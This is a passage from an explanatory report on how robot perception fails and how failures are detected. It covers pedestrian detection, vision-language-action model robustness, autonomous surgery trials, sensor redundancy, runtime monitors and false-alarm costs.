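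Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, while the four specialised pedestrian detectors showed no significant difference by skin tone, so the results don't support a simple claim of bias in either direction. The labels come from a single US dataset with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians. The earlier findings may still have been right for the detectors and images studied, so a robot maker would have to test its own software. The gap for women appeared mainly at night.

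#### People who are partly hidden

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The miss rate was an average of 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for part of the head.

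This is a particular problem on pavements, where bins, planters and parked cars hide people's legs, and a low camera sees less over them. The detectors also did worse with people standing with their legs together, as someone waiting at a crossing might, and with people seen from the side, as a pedestrian walking across the robot's path would be.

#### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors on images of people with mobility aids and then tested them. They measured average precision, which combines missed and false detections into one score, where 100% is perfect. YOLOX, which had the best overall score, reached 88.9% for people propelling their own wheelchair, 66.2% for pedestrians without an aid and 16.2% for people with a cane. No detector scored above 26.5% for cane users.

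The detectors often labelled a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian, which counts as an error in this test, so the low score for canes doesn't mean that they missed most of the people holding them. A robot that stops for all pedestrians would still stop for a cane user labelled this way. The mistake matters more if the robot is supposed to leave extra room for someone who may not see it.

The wheelchair score is encouraging but probably overstates the detectors' ability. Graduate students played the wheelchair users in staged scenes in one car park, and a camera on a 4-metre pole recorded them all on a single day. Every detector had also trained on wheelchair images from the same car park. The experiment shows that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users, but not whether a detector without that training, on a robot half a metre tall, misses them more often than other people.

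### Robots that learn movements from images

The delivery robots described so far use detection software to list objects and a planner to choose movements. Some newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Researchers have mainly tested these models on robot arms, but the results show how a learned system responds to out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike the data from its training or earlier tests.

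*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered a set of simulated household-style tasks, such as picking up a can of soup, in seven ways. It moved the camera, changed the arm's starting position, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced the background textures, degraded the image, and moved objects or added distracting ones. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test has 10,030 variants. The table gives the success rates of three models, plus a second version of one of them without a wrist camera.

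| Disturbance | OpenVLA | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera moved | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Different starting position | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Degraded image | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
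| Objects moved or added | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

A high score in familiar conditions did not reliably predict a high score when conditions changed. The model π₀ completed 94.2% of the ordinary tasks but only 15.8% after the camera moved. The wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT a great deal because it stayed close to the objects when the main view changed. Some apparent robustness was misleading. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, which suggests that it had not been using them.

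Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all the disturbances, but only 60.9% when the camera moves. Training on a wider range of views helps with camera changes. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained only on the normal view succeeded 16.8% of the time after camera changes. Adding other views to the training raised this to 74.7% but lowered success with the normal view from 91.1% to 78.7%. Training the model to choose consistent movements for two views of the same moment gave 87.2% success after camera changes and 94.2% with the normal view.

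The model was retrained with moved cameras before the test, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle disturbances that nobody anticipated. A delivery robot's camera can also shift on its mount after a knock. But these tests involve simulated arms at a table, and a failed task may mean only that a can was left in the wrong place.

### From missed detections to injuries

A robot's chance of failing to see a person before it has to brake depends on how often its detector misses people in single images and on whether those misses are independent. Suppose the detector misses 20% of people in single photographs, and the robot takes ten images in the second before it has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the same thing hides the person in every image, the chance is still one in five. Clear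 glass or a wet lens is closer to the second case, but a benchmark of separate photographs doesn't measure whether misses persist from one image to the next.

The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold, the minimum score at which the software reports a person. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the miss rate of one detector, YOLOv12-S, from 19.8% to 62.0%. A low threshold misses fewer people but produces more false detections, and constant unnecessary stops make a robot impractical.

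An estimate of injuries needs several quantities that benchmarks leave out:

injuries per km = encounters per km × chance of late detection × chance of contact × chance of injury

An encounter here means someone is in or about to enter the robot's path. Detection is late if the robot can no longer stop in time. The chance of contact depends partly on whether the person steps aside, and crash tests help estimate the chance of injury. If darkness doubled the chance of late detection but the robot met a tenth as many people per kilometre, it would injure a fifth as many people per kilometre at night as by day, although each encounter would be more dangerous.

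Testers could extend the crash test proposed earlier to connect detection to injury. They would leave the robot's normal software running, add a wheelchair, a dummy on the ground and a clean pane of glass to the targets, and repeat the runs by day, at night and with a wet lens. They would record the distance at which the software starts detecting each target continuously and the robot's speed at any contact. They could then compare those speeds with crash-test results for the same robot.

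Measuring rare failures takes many trials, even on a good test track. By the same calculation as for the Tallinn junction, testers would need about 3,000 comparable trials without a failure to show that late detection happens in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Evidence on rarer errors has to come from operators' records, along with the number of encounters in each kind of weather and light.

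## Tests of surgical vision and autonomous surgery

Software for a pavement robot mostly has to find solid objects and avoid them, whereas a surgical robot has to find and touch soft, wet tissue only a few centimetres from its camera. The camera is usually an endoscope, a thin tube with a lens and a lamp at its tip. On most surgical robots the surgeon interprets the video, but a robot that moved instruments by itself would have to work out at least five things from it.

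| What the software must work out | What can mislead it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The outline of each instrument | Pale smoke that resembles metal, blood on the tool, poor light | The robot misjudges where its own tip is |
| The type of tissue | Blood that gives everything the same colour, an artery on an unusual course | A clip or cut on the wrong structure |
| Depth | Reflections from wet surfaces, smoke that blurs the texture | The tip stops short or goes in too far |
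| Deformation | Breathing and bowel movement, with blood or glare over the points that the software follows | The robot aims at where the tissue was a moment ago |
| The stage of the operation | Poor light, an unfamiliar camera, anatomy that makes one stage look like another | The right movement at the wrong time |

*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares autonomous surgery to autonomous driving, with the instrument as the car and the anatomy as the road. On this view the anatomy causes most of the difficulty, because it varies between patients, moves during the operation and includes different organs with similar textures.

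Reflections show how a small mistake in the image becomes a mistake in the patient. An endoscope with two lenses measures depth from the shift between its two images:

Z = fB/s

Here Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and s the shift in pixels. If f is 1,000 pixels and B is 5 mm, tissue 80 mm away shifts by 62.5 pixels. A bright spot on wet tissue is a reflection of the lamp, so it shifts by a different amount from the surface beneath it. If the software measures a shift of 59.5 pixels, it places the surface at 84 mm, and a robot that moved a blade to that depth would cut 4 mm into the tissue.

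### Instruments in smoke, blood and poor light

*SegSTRONG-C* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition for programs that find surgical tools in degraded images. An operator steered two arms of a da Vinci robot in front of animal tissue while a computer recorded the movement. The robot then repeated that movement with a clear view, in front of different tissue, in artificial fog, with fake blood and with the lamp turned down. Because the movement stayed the same, any fall in a program's score should be due to the changed conditions. The effects of movement and visual conditions are harder to separate in video from real operations, because smoke appears where a hot instrument meets tissue and so tends to coincide with particular tool positions.

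The data consist of 17 sequences, each with 300 frames from each of two cameras in every condition. Teams trained their programs on 11 clear sequences and could check them on three more, which also came with changed backgrounds. The organisers ranked the entries on smoky, bloody and dark versions of the last three. Each program had to mark every pixel that belonged to a tool. The main score was the Dice coefficient:

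Dice = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tool pixels that the program marked correctly, FP is the number of pixels it marked by mistake, and FN is the number of tool pixels it missed. A perfect score is 1. The table compares three standard programs, which the organisers trained, with the two strongest entries, from the teams UBCRCL and ICVS-2AI.

| Condition | UNet++ | nnU-Net | Mask2Former | UBCRCL | ICVS-2AI |
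|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Blood | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Smoke | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Low light | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The clear-image scores gave buyers no reason to prefer UNet++ to nnU-Net, but blood lowered one program's score by 4 points out of 100 and the other's by 22. In smoke, the programs sometimes labelled the pale haze as a tool, which is a false detection. Blood covered parts of the tools and led to missed detections, and low light caused both kinds of error.

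The paper's abstract gives the winners an average score of 0.939 across the three disturbances. That figure averages the best score in each condition, and those scores came from two different teams. The best single entry, from ICVS-2AI, averaged 0.930.

Both teams prepared for the disturbances by altering their training images. UBCRCL darkened some images, added fog to others and covered random patches. It also gave its program an estimated depth for every pixel. ICVS-2AI used 1,496 clear and 220 smoky images from keyhole operations to train a second program, which added realistic smoke to the clear training frames. These methods worked well, but the organisers had announced the types of disturbance in advance. Ding and colleagues warn against assuming the same robustness to disturbances that the competition left out. A smear of fat on the lens would be one example.

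The organisers also retrained UNet++ on images from each degraded condition. Its score rose to about 0.97 in smoke and 0.96 with blood, close to its score on clear images, but only to 0.94 in low light. Most of the loss in smoke and blood therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with those conditions, which more training data can fix. The low-light images lacked some of the detail, so brighter lighting may help more than better software.

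A program can get a high Dice score and still make a dangerous mistake. If the tip makes up 2% of a tool's pixels and the program misses only the tip, it still scores 0.99, even though the tip does the cutting. The tools in the competition also moved without touching the tissue, and the programs did not have to identify the tissue.

### Depth and timing in live operations

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, report measurements taken in conditions much closer to a real operation. Before training a two-armed robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits, they had to decide how to measure the position of the surgeon's instruments during the demonstrations.

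Video did not locate the instruments accurately enough. In published benchmarks cited by the researchers, the best programs that locate an instrument from images alone had errors of 2.6 to 3.0 mm in a clear view and 5.4 to 12.4 mm when something hid part of the tool. On the team's own equipment, a simple method based on the edges of the instrument's shaft had a median error of 10.7 mm. The researchers therefore fixed small sensors to the instruments, which reduced the depth error to about 1.4 mm.

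The sensor's timing mattered as much as its accuracy. The first version reported depth about a third of a second later than the instrument's angle. Yee and colleagues trained one control program with this lag corrected and another without the correction, then ran each 16 times in a simulator. The corrected program safely lifted the appendix in 13 runs and the uncorrected one in three. But the uncorrected program had been slightly better at predicting the surgeon's recorded movements, so a developer who tested only on recordings would have chosen it.

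The same thing happened when the team retrained more of the image-processing network. The error on recordings fell steadily, while the share of simulated runs that ended in a safety violation rose from 6% to 69%. A violation meant the instrument's shaft had moved more than 10 mm from its intended entry point into the body. Scores on stored video, including those in SegSTRONG-C, are therefore a weak guide to how safely a robot will move.

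The software almost completely failed to recognize the stage of the operation. The team divided the procedure into four stages: approach and grasp, lift, approach to cut, and cut. In the live rabbits, the software agreed with the surgeon on 24.6% of the control steps, about the same as the 25% expected from random guessing. Yee and colleagues attribute this to the endoscope used in the live operations, whose images differed from the training video and were therefore out-of-distribution. The surgeon had to select each stage with a key.

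This error could have been serious if the software had been controlling the operation. In the simulator, the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue in 13 of 16 runs when it received the correct stage, but in four when software trained on demonstration video predicted the stage.

### What marketed robots decide for themselves

The robots that hospitals can buy avoid most of these problems by leaving the decisions to people. Lee and colleagues examined 49 cleared systems. When their count ended in December 2023, 86% were at level 1 of five, under continuous surgeon control, and none was above level 3.

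The three level-3 robots have narrow jobs, and none decides where to cut an artery or a bile duct. The TSolution One mills bone, another robot proposes where to take samples from the prostate and positions a guide for the needle, and the third removes hair follicles for transplants.

Machine learning had a small part in these 49 robots. Two manufacturers had reported machine learning features to the FDA, which helped with registration, camera control and measurement. Marketing for three other robots mentioned machine learning, but their FDA summaries did not. Lee and colleagues found accompanying clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3.

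Other scales rate much the same machines differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial surgical robots at level 0, meaning no autonomy. Gumbs and colleagues put laser eye surgery at level 4, because the lasers cut a flap and reshape the eye's surface in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters. No hand guides these lasers as they cut, but they follow a fixed plan, and the surgeon first docks the eye to the device.

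### STAR and the pig bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches two ends of bowel together. In 2016, Shademan and colleagues reported that it had done so in pigs under supervision, with more even stitching than surgeons achieved by hand, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. A keyhole version followed in 2022. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the 2022 trial used four animals and that STAR placed its needle more consistently than expert surgeons, with more regular stitch spacing and depth.

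To make the scene easier to interpret, the researchers gave STAR an endoscope that combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light, and they marked the tissue where the robot was to work. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a person approved the plan before the robot carried it out. The robot's task was to join the bowel, which is one part of an operation.

In later live-animal tests, STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, with an average of 0.34 "hesitancies" per stitch, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. The two figures are consistent if each failed stitch needed about one more attempt. The even spacing therefore describes the finished row, after about a third of the stitches had been corrected. Such corrections are acceptable when the robot can withdraw the needle and try again.

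### SRT-H and eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced STAR's hand-built planning with software that learned from demonstrations. The software controlled a da Vinci robot and needed no markers. It completed the task on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the body and had not been used in training.

The robot had to grip the gallbladder, place clips on the duct that drains it and the artery that supplies it, and cut each tube between the clips, in 17 steps. The researchers' web page for *SRT-H* describes these as the clipping and cutting portions of a gallbladder removal. In a patient, a surgeon must first find the two tubes and free them from the surrounding tissue, and later detach the gallbladder from the liver. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* therefore overstates what the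 robot did.

Two programs control the robot. Every three seconds, a planner processes the five latest endoscope images and generates an instruction in plain English, such as to move the left gripper closer. A movement program combines the instruction with the current images, including those from cameras on the robot's wrists, and produces about two seconds of motion. The team recorded about 18,000 short training demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some, the operator deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

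The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. The team's videos show it missing the gallbladder with the gripper, overshooting with the clip applier and aiming a clip at both tubes at once, then correcting each mistake. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, reports that the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose correctly among 18 kinds of corrective movement 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, a 97% success rate means about three wrong instructions in five minutes. Since all eight procedures succeeded, most such mistakes must have been harmless or brief.

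The robot still needed a person to load new clips and exchange the clip applier for the cutter, as a surgical nurse normally would, and it paused while this was done. The researchers describe the trials as free of human intervention, which is fair if it means that nobody steered or corrected the robot.

Compared with an expert surgeon, the robot moved less and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. For this comparison, the researchers altered the robot's instruments to perform the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could use the same tissue afterwards. The comparison therefore provides evidence about movement but little evidence about the quality of the cuts.

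*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates robot control programs on the same kind of task, counts a first clip as successful if it goes on the correct tube and stays there when the applier opens. This is a sensible test of the robot's control, but a patient also needs the clip to hold for days without leaking, which can't be tested on an organ on a bench.

#### From eight successes to a failure rate

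The method used for the Tallinn junction also gives an upper limit for p, the chance of failure on one gallbladder:

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 31%

The true failure rate may be far lower, but a trial on eight organs can't rule out failure in almost one in three operations. Counting the 136 individual steps instead gives an upper limit of 2.2% per step, which compounds to the same 31% over the 17 steps of an operation. The calculation covers only organs like the eight in the trial, which people had prepared in a similar way.

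The researchers explain on their web page that longer procedures are more likely to fail because every step has to succeed. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 17 steps in 84% of attempts. A team would need to operate on about 300 organs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one procedure in a hundred fails. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean 7,000 failures a year if robots did all of these operations.

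#### Mistakes that can't be undone

Kim and colleagues argue on their web page that no robot learning system is perfect, and that it is better to build one that recovers from small, non-critical mistakes and that a person can easily redirect, for example by speaking to it. This seems right for a missed grip, because the gripper opens, moves and closes again, and the patient is no worse off.

No later movement can undo a cut through the wrong duct, so the robot has to detect the error before the blades close. Its planner processes images of the scene every three seconds, and scissors can close much faster. The movement program also receives the images and might react sooner, but the published success rate doesn't show how reliably it would. In the team's most encouraging example, the clip applier was aimed at both tubes and the planner redirected it to one. A trial of this kind of safety would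 deliberately present the robot with wrong targets and count how often it stopped before clipping or cutting.

The tissue in the trial also did not bleed or move with breathing. The team tried red dye, which was absent from the software's training data, and reports that the software still performed well. Dye on a still organ is a fair first test of changed colours, but flowing blood also hides the tubes and keeps changing the image.

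### Live animals and patients since 2025

*Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) presents GR00T-H, a general model for surgical robots that was trained on a much broader collection of data than SRT-H. In tests under changed conditions, it completed an average of 54% of individual sub-tasks, compared with 30% for a model without the surgical training. The researchers reported sub-tasks because few attempts succeeded from beginning to end, even in familiar conditions. If each sub-task had an independent 54% chance of success, a robot would complete four in a row less than 9% of the time. These results show how far SRT-H's perfect score on one prepared task is from general skill. They don't show that GR00T-H is the weaker system, because the two were tested on different tasks.

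The rabbit trial is the most direct test of a learned system in living tissue. Yee and colleagues recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, then let the robot operate on four others. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, selected each stage and could take over at any moment. In three rabbits, the robot moved from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. It was in control for 15 to 34 seconds, including 3 to 5 seconds spent burning through tissue with electric current.

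In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before the learned software could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality. The researchers attribute the failure to the arm's controller and not to the learned software, which is a reasonable diagnosis, but a hospital would still count the operation as one the robot did not complete. Even if the fourth animal is excluded, three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

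The trial has other limits. It took place on a single day, several of the researchers work for a company called Rosota, and a person had to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached because its own estimates from the video were no better than chance. But the trial answers one objection to SRT-H, since the animals were breathing and the robot divided living tissue. Yee and colleagues' main reason for optimism is their sensors, which let surgeons record demonstrations with ordinary instruments, without taking up time on a robot. Most keyhole surgery still uses such instruments. The team has released its recordings, and the dataset of 34 gallbladders in *ImitateCholec* is also public, so other groups can test their software on the same material.

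*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes a trial in which a senior surgeon used a console to control humanoid robots as they removed gallbladders from two live pigs. The robots were not autonomous, but the trial is still relevant to perception because the pigs' breathing and a slow drift of the robots' bases kept moving the points where the instruments entered the body. A robot that relied on fixed entry points would have been using outdated positions.

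The clearest examples of autonomous surgery in people involve bone. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that Guo and colleagues used after reconstruction of an upper jaw. The robot planned the position, angle and depth of the implants from a scan, drilled the holes and inserted the implants, while an infrared camera tracked small movements of the patient's head. Because a jaw keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, the robot could rely on registration and tracking, without having to recognise a duct under blood and smoke or predict how tissue would stretch. Evidence on autonomous soft-tissue surgery still comes mostly from animals and from organs outside the body.

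## Methods for detecting perception errors and limiting their effect

No detector in the tests of pavement or surgical vision found everything it should have. Engineers therefore add methods that catch errors before a robot acts on them, and rules that limit the robot's speed or keep it at a distance so that uncaught errors do less harm. Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions that may not hold on a street or in an operating theatre.

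### Several sensors with a shared weakness

Redundancy means giving several components the same job, so that one can succeed where another fails. Suppose a robot has three sensors and each misses an obstacle in 1% of encounters. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same obstacle is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million encounters. Now suppose that one miss in ten has a cause that affects all three sensors together, such as clear glass. These shared misses occur in 10% of 1% of encounters, which is one in a thousand. The remaining misses add less than one in a million. The robot is therefore about a thousand times as likely to miss an obstacle completely as the simple multiplication suggests.

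A fourth sensor with the same weakness would leave the rate at one in a thousand. Removing every fault that affects only one sensor would barely change it either, so the engineer has to deal with the shared cause.

One way to detect perception errors and limit their effect is to combine sensors that work on different physical principles. A camera and a lidar can both miss clear glass, as may have happened when all three of Serve's sensors missed a bus shelter, but glass reflects sound well. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that radar works in the dark and in bad weather. However, radio waves that bounce off several surfaces can produce ghost objects, which are less of a problem if the other sensors don't produce the same ones.

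Sensors with different hardware can still fail together if their software has the same weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and lidar both missing a stationary object because their algorithms have trouble separating it from the background. It concludes that using different sensing principles can reduce such shared weaknesses but not remove them entirely. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found signs of the same problem in neural networks, the learned programs that most detectors use. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions still made related mistakes. Digits are very different from street scenes, and the paper says the result doesn't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. But the result is a good reason to measure how often sensors fail together instead of multiplying their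 separate error rates.

Redundancy can also hide a fault. Possenti and colleagues explain that many systems for combining sensors give less weight to a degraded one, which keeps the robot's overall perception accurate but doesn't identify the faulty sensor or the reason. A robot with a failing lidar could work normally for weeks on its camera alone, without its operator knowing that it had lost a safeguard. The robot needs to report the fault as well as compensate for it.

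### What to do when sensors disagree

Suppose three sensors each miss 1% of obstacles and report a false obstacle in 1% of clear scenes, with independent errors. The robot's error rates then depend on how many sensors must report an obstacle before it stops.

| The robot stops if | Obstacles missed | Needless stops in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports an obstacle | 0.0001% | 3% |
| At least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |
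| All three do | 3% | 0.0001% |

If a robot relies on a majority vote of its sensors and only the ultrasonic sensor detects the glass of a bus shelter, the camera and the lidar outvote it and the robot drives on. A robot approaching a possible obstacle should therefore respond to a credible detection by any one sensor. When an action is dangerous if unnecessary, the robot should take it only if several independent sensors agree that it is needed. For example, a drone should shut off its motors only when several such sensors agree that it has landed.

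When its sensors disagree, a pavement robot can slow down and take more readings, then stop if the disagreement persists. At a kerb, it can wait. A surgeon whose navigation display conflicts with the visible anatomy can pause and touch a known landmark before cutting.

Software that compares readings from two sensors has to account for their delays. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (2019) describes a demonstration in which someone drove a small rover towards a wall by remote control while software compared readings from its sonar, lidar and depth camera. When an obstacle appeared in front of the rover, the software reported faults because the sonar readings had the wrong timestamps. On a moving robot, such timing errors can make readings from two accurate sensors appear inconsistent.

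### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software that checks the perception system while it runs and can trigger a safe response. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes three approaches. Some monitors use past experience, such as a record of places where the detector has failed. Others look for inconsistencies between sensors, between models or over time. The rest rely on the perception software's confidence estimates, which is risky because a detector can assign high confidence to a wrong result.

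Checks over time rely on the fact that solid objects don't vanish. If software tracks a pedestrian for two seconds and then reports empty pavement where the person was, a monitor can keep treating the space as occupied until another sensor confirms that it is clear. If a map records the position of each pedestrian signal, the monitor can also reject a green light that appears in the wrong place. This check would have been difficult at the Tallinn junction, because the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's viewpoint.

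A monitor that detects an inconsistency must also identify which part is faulty. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) uses a diagnostic graph, which links the parts of a perception system to tests that compare their outputs. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar while those two agree, the camera is probably faulty. The researchers report that their monitors could prevent accidents in realistic driving scenarios and needed very little computing time.

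Consistency checks can't detect an error that appears in all the data they compare. If every sensor misses a pane of glass in every reading and the map doesn't include it, there is no disagreement for the checks to detect.

#### Unfamiliar input

Some monitors check for out-of-distribution input, meaning data unlike the software's training data, because the software is more likely to make mistakes with it. One method reduces each image to a list of numbers and measures how far these are from the numbers for the training images. Another trains several copies of a model from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to be similar for familiar scenes and different for unfamiliar ones, so the monitor raises an alarm when the outputs differ widely.

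Detecting unfamiliar images catches only some perception errors and can raise needless alarms. A pedestrian in an unusual costume may trigger an alarm even though the robot's object detector recognises the pedestrian without difficulty. A street seen through a clean pane of glass looks like any other street, so the robot can miss the glass without triggering an alarm.

Such detectors have performed modestly in tests. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares five of them as monitors of a learned robot controller. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5. On tasks that were new to the monitors, the five scored between 0.55 and 0.70. On a physical robot, one of them scored 0.78 on familiar kitchen tasks and 0.63 on new ones, but 0.68 on both familiar and new tasks with cubes.

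Detection scores fall further when very few false alarms are allowed. *RAPT* (2026) tested monitors for humanoid robots in simulation and allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of runs. At that setting, several monitors missed many abnormal runs, even though they separated normal from abnormal runs reasonably well overall. This happened because the most unusual normal runs had anomaly scores as high as those of some abnormal runs.

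A monitor may also flag normal surgical practice as unfamiliar. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between several copies of a model to decide when a simulated stitching robot should return control to the surgeon. The monitor reacted strongly when they moved the camera to a poor angle. They acknowledge that surgeons move the camera all the time and that the software would ideally work from any viewpoint.

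In one example, the same monitor was slow to detect a much more serious problem. The robot dropped its needle at step 8, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until step 30. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the gripper or the practice tissue hid most of the needle, so the image hardly changed when it fell.

### Monitors on physical robots

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed tests on surgical hardware. The researchers monitored a robot controller that had learned four tasks from human demonstrations. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle and put a ring over a post. In the physical tests, a da Vinci Research Kit, the laboratory version of the da Vinci surgical robot, pulled back tissue and inserted a small tube.

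The monitor contains a model trained only on successful demonstrations. The model uses recent images and the commanded movements to predict what the camera should show four control steps later. If the real image is too unlikely given this prediction, the monitor raises an alarm. It can therefore detect that an instrument is not responding to a command even when no single image looks strange.

The researchers tested it on 90 failures that arose naturally and 230 that they caused, for example by opening the gripper, moving the tissue, adding artificial blood to the images or freezing the camera. With images from the camera on the robot's wrist, the version with the best reported results detected 95.6% of failures and gave a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

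These results are promising, but the averages were slightly worse when the researchers trained the monitor four times from different starting points, at 93.4% detected and 4.7% false alarms. They measured the delay by replaying recordings, so the trial doesn't show whether a robot would have stopped in time. An instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second travels almost a centimetre in 0.98 seconds. The 95.6% detection rate covers dropped objects, badly executed movements and other failures as well as perception errors.

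In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that had to move pieces of chicken and beef into a given shape, using a model trained entirely on simulated boxes. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials under familiar conditions but in only 1 of 15 with an unfamiliar shape, a poor grip or a task that needed several different movements. The team therefore ran five copies of the model and made the robot ask for human help when the disagreement among the copies changed in a way that had preceded earlier failures.

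In 40 trials, the robot alone would have failed 21 times. A monitor based on disagreement about position triggered a request for help in 19 of those 21 trials, and in 4 of the 19 trials in which the robot would have succeeded. The reported success rate rose from 47.5% to 95%, but the 95% includes the trials in which a person finished the task after a request for help. Adding a check on rotation caught one more failure but raised the number of needless requests from 4 to 9.

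Factory-style tasks allow a more complete test because a robot can often repair a mistake and continue. In a packing task on a physical robot, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The software took about 0.2 seconds to process each set of observations. It triggered no needless recoveries in 40 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 7% per trial. *ReAP* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on cloth folding, plate stacking and cube picking. In that experiment, the monitor recorded its alarms without interrupting the robot, so the score does not show whether it can prevent failures.

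### The cost of a false alarm

Even with a false alarm rate of 2.5%, a monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones if failures are rare. Suppose a monitor with the figures from Huang and colleagues checks 1,000 procedures, of which 10 go wrong. It raises about 10 correct alarms and about 25 false ones. If only one procedure goes wrong, it raises about one correct alarm and 25 false ones, and a surgeon may start to ignore its alarms.

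An interruption in the middle of an operation can itself cause trouble. If the robot hands over control with a needle halfway through tissue, the surgeon has to understand the situation quickly and continue from an awkward position. Thompson and colleagues add that an unnecessary request can distract a surgeon from another patient or robot. They express the total cost as

missed failures + (false alarms × chance that a false alarm leads to a failure elsewhere)

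If one false alarm in 100 leads to a failure elsewhere, 100 false alarms do as much harm as one missed failure. The researchers don't assign a value to that chance because it depends on the hospital. For example, a surgeon watching a single robot can tolerate more false alarms than a surgeon supervising several.

On a road, false alarms accumulate quickly because a monitor checks every image. Suppose it processes ten images a second and wrongly stops the robot after one image in 1,000. A four-second crossing contains 40 images, so about 4% of crossings would include a needless stop. A fleet making 100,000 crossings a day would stop needlessly in traffic about 3,900 times a day. Waiting until three images in a row look wrong would greatly reduce this number if the false alarms are independent. It would also delay every correct alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 8 km/h would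 travel another 0.44 metres.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculates how many false alarms are worth accepting for a robot that stops and restarts its task after each alarm. Even if a monitor recognised every failure immediately, the robot would do better without it if the false alarm rate exceeded about 2.8% to 3.3%. The calculation considers what it takes to complete a task and ignores traffic, so these figures can't be used as a limit for delivery robots. But the same method could give different limits for different places. A needless stop does little harm while a pavement robot waits at the kerb, so its monitor can be very sensitive there, but stopping in front of a bus may be as dangerous as the suspected error.

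### Conformal prediction

Monitors check whether the perception software's output is reliable enough to use. Another approach is to use the output but add a margin for error. Conformal prediction calculates that margin from past errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

Suppose engineers place 99 obstacles at known distances and record how much the robot overestimates each one. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they want a margin that is large enough 95% of the time, they choose the error in position

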